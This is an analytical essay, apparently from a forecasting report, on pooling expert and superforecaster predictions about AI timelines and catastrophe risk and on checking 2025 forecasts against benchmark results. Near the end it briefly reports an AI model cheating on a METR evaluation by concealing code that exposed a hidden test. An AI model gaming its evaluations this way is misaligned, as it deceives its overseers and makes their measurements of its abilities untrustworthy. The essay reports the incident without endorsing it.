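The summer 2025 weights are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. The Chicago Fed survey mostly fixed this by asking for the probability that each scenario "will be the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts at the end of 2030.

Under the new wording, Ann and Ben, the two invented forecasters, would give different answers. Both predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the vote, although Ann gave it a 5% chance of happening and Ben 35%. Each expects it to win the vote only if progress really is rapid, so they would now answer with their own probabilities. The experts could still pick the wrong scenario in 2030, but forecasters would no longer have to predict the size of the vote.

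The weights are also almost a year older than the catastrophe forecasts. LEAP members answered the scenario question again in the shortened Chicago Fed survey in February and March 2026. Karger and colleagues report medians of 23.7%, 50.2% and 20.0%. These add up to 93.9%, so the table shows them rescaled to total 100%.

| Weights (slow / moderate / rapid) | Total if m = 2% | Total if m = 6% | Total if m = 10% |
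|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, summer 2025: 28 / 49 / 23 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| LEAP experts, early 2026, rescaled: 25.2 / 53.5 / 21.3 | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Chicago Fed economists: 38.6 / 47.4 / 14.0 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 6.9% |

Replacing the weights changes the result by less than one percentage point, while the unknown risk under moderate progress could change it by about four. A published risk figure for the moderate scenario would therefore improve this calculation more than better weights would.

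The catastrophe figures are medians, which creates a larger problem. Using medians worked well in the test with economic growth because those answers are spread fairly evenly around the middle. Estimates of catastrophic risk usually have a long upper tail, so the mean is probably well above 4%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was about three times the median.

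The panel's total probabilities of an AI catastrophe, about 4% by 2100 and 2% by 2050, are lower than the 12% and 5% given by AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Both sets of figures are medians, so the difference does not come from how the forecasts were combined. It may come from recruitment, since the tournament's figures come from only 30 AI experts, who had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk.

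### Does rapid progress cause the extra risk?

A forecast conditional on a given speed of progress also reflects whatever else tends to be true in futures with that speed. The five-fold gap between slow and rapid progress may therefore not be due to speed alone.

Government control of AI is one possible example. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block or limit the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Firm control could slow progress and also make AI safer at any given speed. Suppose the risk is 1% with firm control and 11% with weak control, and speed itself makes no difference. Suppose too that control is weak in 90% of the rapid futures and in only 10% of the slow ones:

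Rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

Slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are exactly the panel's figures, although in this example slowing AI down without strengthening control would save nobody.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts show an effect of this kind. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $70 billion to the FBI in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. For 2026, the forecasts were $31 billion and $25 billion. Progress made after 2026 cannot affect losses in 2026, so the forecasters must have inferred something about 2026 from the state of AI in 2030. Most likely they reasoned that if AI progress is rapid by 2030, it is already faster in 2026.

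In a footnote about jobs, Karger and colleagues similarly write that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in ways beyond AI's capabilities, so the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect". The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

Some of the evidence does favour a causal reading. The experts explain the difference by saying that society has less time to adapt, which is an effect of speed itself. And if rapid futures were just more turbulent, with more wars for example, the risk from causes other than AI should also be higher in them. The rough calculation above puts that risk at about 5 points in both scenarios, though the same pattern could appear if experts blame AI for every kind of catastrophe.

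The cause of the gap doesn't affect the overall risk of about 4%, because the weighted sum needs only the risk in each kind of future. But the cause matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to slow AI down. The 8-point difference would be a poor estimate of what a slowdown would achieve, and the survey doesn't show how far off it would be.

### Whether people who expect rapid progress expect worse outcomes

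The comparison so far is between each person's expectations for two futures. It doesn't show whether the people who think rapid progress is likely also expect the worst from it. If they do, multiplying the group's averages understates its mean risk. For experts A and B in the earlier example, multiplying the averages gave 10.5%, but the mean of their individual products was 18.1%.

Older surveys provide slight evidence of such a link. The AGI conference group in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the AI Impacts respondents who had studied in Asia both gave early dates and were more worried. But these are differences between groups and may not hold for individuals.

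The Chicago Fed paper has evidence from individual answers, though only about the economy. Karger and colleagues split each group of respondents by whether they gave rapid progress a higher chance than the median respondent did, then compared the two halves' forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| Median forecast if progress is rapid | Rapid progress less likely | Rapid progress more likely |
|---|---|---|
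| Growth to 2030, economists | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth to 2030, AI professionals | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Adults in labour force in 2050, economists | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| Adults in labour force in 2050, AI professionals | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Adults in labour force in 2050, superforecasters | 50.0% | 58.0% |

The growth forecasts show no consistent pattern. People who gave rapid progress a higher probability expected a smaller fall in the labour force. The same is true of the public, and of all four groups' forecasts for 2030. The differences are small compared with the spread within each half, and some halves contain as few as 15 people. Still, the direction is the opposite of what the older surveys suggest. Perhaps people who consider a scenario far-fetched also imagine a more extreme version of it.

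The institute has not published a similar split for catastrophe, but the possible error is easy to estimate. In early 2026, the middle half of LEAP experts gave rapid progress between a 10% and a 30% chance. If these answers and the experts' estimates of catastrophe under rapid progress each have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.3, their covariance is 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.7 percentage points. Adding that to the mean risk would matter, but much less than replacing the medians with means.

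Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the forecasts comes from the speed of progress. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, differences between scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the total variance, because rapid progress has a low probability and growth is still very uncertain within each scenario. With a 14% chance of rapid progress and a one-point gap in average growth between it and the other scenarios, the variance from the scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, out of a total of 1.49², or 2.2.

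Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about AI, not about its economic effects. Economists may have understood "rapid" differently, which would make some disagreements about AI look like disagreements about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations described the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

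In the tournament, too, different expectations about when AGI would arrive explained little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. More accurate timing forecasts would therefore probably leave most of the disagreement about outcomes unresolved.

### Adding up the good and the bad

The panel's forecasts measure different things in different units, so they do not produce an overall verdict of good, neutral or bad. Even two forecasts about deaths are hard to combine. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of today's 8 billion people. The panel puts its probability 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, or at least 64 million more expected deaths by 2100. The panel also forecasts that rapid progress would prevent about 1.15 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If that difference lasted for 50 years, it would save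 about 58 million lives.

These totals are nearly equal, but the gain is larger than the loss when both are measured in years of life. If each victim of the catastrophe lost 40 years, the expected loss would be about 2.6 billion years. Ten more years for each of 340 million Americans would be 3.4 billion years, without counting anyone in other countries. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and people disagree deeply about how to count that.

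The forecast life expectancy of 95 years is a median, which a 10% chance of catastrophe hardly moves. It describes how long people would live if things went more or less as expected, and doesn't include that risk.

Separate forecasts also don't show which outcomes would occur together. Under rapid progress, the median expert gives a 50% chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 5% in 2050 and a 25% chance that two more large democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The chance of high growth without that loss of democracy could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how likely the two are to occur together.

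In the Chicago Fed survey, the economists who expected the most benefit also expected the most disruption. Those who forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress gave a median forecast of 46.6% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58.0% among the other economists. The overall medians for growth and labour force participation don't show that many respondents expected either a modest change in both or a dramatic change in both.

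AI Impacts avoided these difficulties by having respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents had to weigh the benefits and harms themselves, and nobody can see how they did it. The panel's separate measures are easier to check against events, but readers must do the weighing. Asking the panel to make the same five-way division for both slow and rapid progress would show whether the experts think the added benefits of rapid progress are worth the added danger.

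## Pooling surveys with models, markets and forecasting groups

Most of the pooled forecasts so far come from people who answered the same questionnaire, but an analyst may also want to include timing forecasts from mathematical models, forecasting websites and small groups of practised forecasters. The research group Epoch AI tried this in a 2023 literature review of ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). When pooled, the five forecasts from models gave a 50% chance by 2089, and the five based on judgment gave a 50% chance by 2045.

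Many forecasts have since moved much earlier. By November 2026, several forecasters gave about even odds that AI would match or outdo people at most cognitive work before 2028. The review is still a good example of the method because Epoch AI published the inputs and weights, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### Ten forecasts and their weights

Epoch AI separated the results of explicit models from people's overall judgments. Eight staff members then weighted the five forecasts in each set. They considered how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each person making a judgment was to be well calibrated on this question.

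The five judgments came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Metaculus (a website that pools its users' predictions), the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Cotra and Karnofsky both then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Year of 50% chance | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
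| Semi-informative priors (Tom Davidson) | 11% | after 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | 8% | after 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 3% |
| *Pooled models* | 27% | 2089 | |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's own forecast | 60% | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 12% |
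| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 8% |
| *Pooled judgments* | 57% | 2045 | |

Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train a machine with general intelligence, and when somebody could afford it. The estimates of computation range from 10²⁴ operations, based on what a brain does in a lifetime, to 10⁵², based on all the computation evolution needed to produce a brain.

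Davidson's model treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and leaves out almost everything about how AI works. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, the first attempt has an even chance of success. If each year from 1956 to 2019 counts as one failure, there were 64 failures, and the rule gives a 16/81 chance of success in the next 16 years, or about 20%. But few people would have given the first year of AI research an even chance. If that year had a 1 in 300 chance instead, the chance for the same 16 years falls to 16/379, or about 4%.

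The phase-transitions model counts how many times the world economy doubled between past jumps in its growth rate. The insights model estimates how many of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and the emulation model estimates when they could copy a human brain in software.

### Why the two sets got different pooling rules

Epoch AI used the weighted mean of probabilities for the models, on the grounds that each starts from different assumptions:

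P(arrival) = P(model 1's assumptions hold) × P(arrival, given those assumptions) + … + P(model 5's assumptions hold) × P(arrival, given those assumptions)

The formula is correct if exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true. That doesn't fit whole brain emulation, which is a separate route to advanced AI rather than a rival theory about the same route. If machine learning has a 47% chance of producing advanced AI by 2050 and emulation has an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%. Any average of the two falls between 25% and 47%. The staff gave emulation only 3% of the weight, so the mistake hardly affects the result.

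Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts using the weighted geometric mean of odds because each forecast was someone's all-things-considered opinion. The choice made almost no difference for 2050, since this rule and the alternative both give 57%.

Curve fitting had a more visible effect. The pooled models give an 8% chance by 2030, but the weighted average of the five models' own figures (8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%) is 6%. The extra two percentage points presumably come from the gamma curves that Epoch AI fitted to each forecast before pooling.

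Karnofsky's forecast shows how far a fitted curve can go beyond what a person wrote. He gave more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the last two figures, and that curve gives 24% by 2030. The review warns that the fit probably misses important parts of Karnofsky's view, but the pool still includes the 24%.

### How much the weights mattered

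The staff disagreed widely about the weights, which the averages don't show. One person gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights, applied to the published figures, give a 41% chance by 2050. The second person's give 16% by 2050 and only 33% by 2100. Pooling the judgments gives much closer results, between 54% and 59% by 2050 with any of the eight people's weights.

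The weights also determine how much each forecaster counts. Samotsvety's eight forecasters shared 40% of the weight, while the 738 researchers in the AI Impacts survey shared 8%, so one forecaster counted about 460 times as much as one researcher. Such a large gap is defensible because counting everyone equally would have given the other judgments almost no influence and treated 738 answers to the same few questions as 738 independent pieces of evidence.

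Epoch AI pooled models and judgments separately because it regarded the models as material for forming a starting opinion and the judgments as opinions people hold after considering such material. Cotra's forecast, for example, is an update of the biological anchors model, so pooling both sets would count that model at least twice.

### Samotsvety's forecasts, pooled in two ways

Samotsvety's members have strong forecasting records, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year. In January 2023, at Epoch AI's request, eight of them forecast when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test. In this test, the judges try hard to identify the machine, and the human contestants try hard to prove they are human. The AI would have to compete with people who are more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts.

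Samotsvety published all eight sets of answers. David Atkinson, who added them to Epoch AI's review, pooled them again by fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the eight | 20% | 44% | 67% |
| Highest of the eight | 40% | 75% | 93% |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds, original answers | 30% | 63% | 82% |
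| Geometric mean of odds, Atkinson's fitted curves | 28% | 59% | 89% |

When the original answers are pooled, the choice of pooling rule changes the result by at most one percentage point, but fitting gamma curves to the answers first changes it by up to seven. Atkinson's 89% for 2100 is higher than the answers of six of the eight forecasters. Two of the eight thought the chance of AGI would never reach 90%, because some other catastrophe might prevent it, but a gamma curve rises towards 100% for every forecaster. The fitted curves therefore leave out the chance that disaster comes first, which is an awkward omission for a combined forecast.

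The forecasts had also changed quickly. The group had previously given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. In the new forecast, the average date for a 50% chance was 2041, although much the same people took part. Samotsvety attributed the change to having thought about the question for longer, relying less on very general models such as Laplace's rule, and having used the latest AI systems.

### Forecasts from late 2026

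Repeating the exercise now would give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The range covers their individual forecasts, all of which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, asks its forecasters about AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Earlier in 2026 its headline date was 2031. By November it had moved to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on experts who now expect superintelligence sooner. Also in November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of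 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do.

Metaculus has two AGI questions with different requirements. In July 2025, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the median dates were 2027 for "weakly general AI" and 2033 for "the first general AI system". These medians are more than a year older than the other forecasts and may have changed a great deal since. The Decoder reported that the date for weak AGI had earlier moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The number of forecasters on that question had grown from about 20 to 747 since it opened, so the date could have moved partly because different people were answering.

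The surveys give much later dates. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that it could do all jobs by 2116. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The age of the AI Impacts survey may explain part of the difference, but the panel answered only about six months before November 2026.

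Metaculus isn't a market in the usual sense, because its users don't trade with one another. Financial markets could in principle provide separate evidence. People who expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, which should push up interest rates. But turning an interest rate into a probability that advanced AI will arrive by a given date requires assumptions about how much growth it would bring and how likely it is to be fatal, so the timing forecast would depend on a forecast of outcomes.

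### What weighting does

Suppose a funder wants to know the chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50%. The surveys have no figure for this milestone and date, so assume that a typical respondent would say 5%.

| Weights | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 1 in favour of the 5% | 14% | 8.7% |

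In the example, nobody forecast any of these four numbers. If the funder thinks each source is equally likely to be right, 27.5% is a sensible estimate. But presenting it as what experts believe would be misleading, because one side gives such AI about a 50% chance and the other gives it almost none. The choice of number can also change a decision. A precaution worth buying only if the chance of arrival is above 10% would be justified under three of the four numbers but not the fourth.

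The funder could base the weights on past accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

Pooling the dates first loses any link between when a source expects advanced AI and how dangerous the source thinks it will be, just as it does within a single survey. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect advanced AI soon and also think companies are not on track to make it safe. Epoch AI's pooled curves contain only dates, so they can't preserve such a link.

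### Different milestones under one name

The three forecasts from November 2026 all put roughly even odds on a date in or near 2028, but they set very different standards. Sentinel's is the strictest, requiring AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Such AI would also meet the AI Futures Project's standard of beating top experts, and AI that beats top experts can presumably do what a typical person can, which is Legg's standard. A consistent forecaster would therefore give Legg's milestone the highest probability by any date and Sentinel's the lowest. If all three answered the same question, their answers would probably be further apart than the published figures, so averaging those figures would hide a disagreement.

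When a reader suggested a more concrete definition, Sentinel replied that it didn't make much sense for a periodical like theirs to "sweat the operationalization". The reader answered that, depending on the definition, their median date could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away. Samotsvety had a similar difficulty with the Turing test, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously capable and valuable. The group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition, which avoids silly edge cases but lets each person forecast something slightly different.

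Forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Sentinel's earlier forecast assumed no catastrophes and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies. Samotsvety's forecasters had to allow for such events, and they thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan. These conditions can matter as much as the definition. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall chance is 40%. An analyst would have to convert every forecast this way before pooling, but most sources don't publish a probability for the condition.

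Even a single group's headline date can be hard to interpret. The five Sentinel forecasters behind the 2031 date had medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The mean of these is about 2036, but the headline date is the middle answer, which would still have been 2031 if the last two people had said "never". If the same five people produced the group's more recent forecast of 2028, at least three of them now expect superintelligence by then, but the other two may not have changed their answers.

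### Shared evidence and double counting

Averaging forecasts reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If five forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent forecasts. The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but there are several reasons to expect a high correlation.

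Some of the groups share members. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, a directory entry for Sentinel's newsletter, lists Nuño Sempere, Tolga Bilge and Vidur Kapur among the authors. They all contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 exercise, as did Eli Lifland, the lead author of the AI Futures Project's update. An analyst who treats the three groups as separate sources may count some people's opinions more than once.

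Separate groups can also depend on the same evidence. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead and their colleagues moved their dates much earlier. The biggest single reason was a report by METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

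METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, every forecast that relies on the report will be too early, and adding more such forecasts to a pool will not correct the error. The AI Futures Project compared several of its own methods, and most gave 2027 as the date when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. But some of these methods used the METR estimate, and others extrapolated either self-reports of how much AI speeds up work or a graph published by Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each method had used separate data.

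Forecasters also adjust their forecasts after reading one another's. Suppose Carol gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and Dan gives it 20%. If Dan reads Carol's forecast and moves halfway towards it, to 40%, the average of their forecasts rises from 40% to 50%. Carol's original opinion now accounts for three-quarters of the average and Dan's for one-quarter, although the analyst meant to weight them equally. Dan may have been right to move, if Carol had better evidence, but it would be a mistake to count his new forecast as independent of hers.

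The remedy would be to ask forecasters for their estimates before they see anyone else's, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did in its first stage. This is hard with public forecasts, because the people who make them have usually followed the debate for years. An analyst can at least group sources that share people or data and give each group one weight. Samotsvety, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project might then share a single weight.

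### Groups that chose the subject

People who forecast AGI in their free time probably find it more plausible than others do. Samotsvety warned that members who consider AI important might have been more likely to take part. Most participants had at least skimmed a long report on the dangers of power-seeking AI.

The choice of forecasting group may greatly affect the result. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21% chance that he would say so by 2050. Less than three months later, Samotsvety's forecasters, who also had excellent records on short-range questions, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and 63% by 2050.

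Factors other than interest in AI could also explain the difference between the forecasts. The two groups forecast different events, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two exercises. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI risk together for weeks, while the tournament covered many other dangers. Someone who trusts Samotsvety more can reasonably argue that interest leads to knowledge, while someone who trusts the tournament's superforecasters more can argue that people without much belief in AGI never join a group like Samotsvety, however much they know.

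Adding more sources doesn't remove selection bias if they attract the same kind of person. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and the AI Futures Project exists to forecast AI. The AI Impacts surveys reduce this bias by starting from a list of published researchers, though only a minority of them reply. Epoch AI's staff nevertheless gave the survey the smallest weight of the five judgments, partly because some of them doubted its method.

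### Why people list outcome forecasts instead of pooling them

Few people have tried to pool outcome forecasts from different sources in this way. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates, a public spreadsheet started in 2020, lists such forecasts without combining them. It includes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, from a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The average of the two is 7.5%, but it is not clear what event that probability would describe. Ord's figure also covers permanent disasters that people could survive, extends about two decades further and is one person's opinion.

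Timing forecasts are easier to put on a common scale than forecasts of outcomes. An analyst can fit a curve to each person's answers and compare the probabilities the curves give for any year, though the fit may be poor. No similar procedure turns a 5% chance of extinction into a chance of permanent disempowerment, or a forecast that assumes advanced AI will exist into one that doesn't assume this. The analyst would need to know how likely the person thought each of the other outcomes was, and most published estimates give only one number.

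Outcome forecasts vary by much larger factors, so the pooled result depends heavily on the method. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. If we ignore the differences between the questions, pooling the three medians by the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8%, and their ordinary mean is 2.8%. Replacing the AI Impacts median with its mean raises the ordinary mean to 5.9%. Listing the forecasts separately shows that the three groups disagree by more than a factor of ten and lets readers check what each group was asked.

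## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score a combined forecast for 2050 or 2100. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can be partly tested much sooner, because many of the people who forecast AGI have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues or mathematical results for the next few years. Forecasts of how it will turn out have almost no such early tests. A forecaster can therefore have a track record on how fast AI improves but none on whether it will do harm.

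### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, invited readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the results. Five of the questions were about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

| | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
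| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
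| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but a little generous for the other benchmarks. On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, but the models gained 47. Their OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low, though the miss looked smaller before Epoch AI corrected the result, which it had first reported as 66.3%. Their forecast was too high only on SWE-Bench Verified.

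The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the answers made these errors cancel, but the pooled forecast depended on how many people happened to answer before the news.

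The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey questions that came closest to outcomes were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three rose. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The three scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their mean is 0.26,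 slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the forecasters showed no sign here of the skill they had shown on benchmarks.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value four times in five. About 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks did, compared with about 65% of those for revenue and public attention together. So the forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well for benchmark scores but were overconfident about revenue and public attention.

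### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, whereas only 38% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least 10%. These views may seem more credible because the same people predicted benchmark results well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the results would "naively" suggest the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

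The inference is naive because a result supports one view over another only if people holding the first view gave it a higher probability. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × P(result, given the early view) / P(result, given the late view)

Suppose a reader thinks HLMI is three times as likely to arrive after 2030 as before. If people who expected it before 2030 had given the 2025 results a 30% chance, and people who expected it later had given them 10%, the reader should now think the earlier and later dates are equally likely. If both groups had given 30%, the results should not change the reader's odds.

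The actual results are close to the second case. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. Higher scores are better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Someone who expects HLMI late may still expect high benchmark scores, because they may think benchmarks reveal little about real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree about how much a high score means, and benchmark forecasts cannot settle that disagreement.

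A few individual forecasters have impressive records. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These rankings are some reason to listen to them about the next year or two, although all three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on questions where they had expected too much progress. The rankings are little evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both have forecast 40% on FrontierMath.

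### The tournament and the panel

The AI Digest's readers were unusually keen followers of AI. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did worse on similar questions. A paper of September 2025 from the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls. These were the average probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

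| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuaLITY: questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Together, the three results favour the experts by roughly two or three to one. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 17 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent, and all three stem from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models after 2022. Across all the tournament's questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, the two groups were equally accurate.

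The institute's later panel has made the same kind of error. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had together solved three different problems. The jump was real but smaller than it looks, and each problem solved adds almost seven percentage points.

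### Task length

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's measure of the longest software task an AI can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

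The forecasters could have predicted this by extrapolating the trend in task length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, estimates that task length at 50% reliability has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and METR says the trend at 80% reliability is very similar. At that rate, task length would double almost twice in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year, reaching 5.9 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 216 days, so they evidently either expected a slowdown or did not extrapolate the trend.

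In their longer forecast, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete an eight-hour task at 80% reliability by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the 129-day trend continued from the April model, AI would reach eight hours by about October 2026, earlier than all three groups forecast.

It is hard to say whether that happened, because the latest published figure is from May. METR's series stops at models released in April 2026, and *The Customer Is the Builder* describes it as no longer actively updated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the April model's figure at 50% reliability was 17.4 hours. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how to treat the model's cheating. In one case, the model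 had concealed code in its submissions to expose a hidden test.

If the institute settles the question by METR's published series and nothing new appears by the end of December, the answer will be 3.1 hours. The experts would deserve little credit for coming so close with their forecast of 3.4, because the published number stopped rising when the measurements stopped. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own November update, reports that the models' abilities kept growing and became harder to measure.

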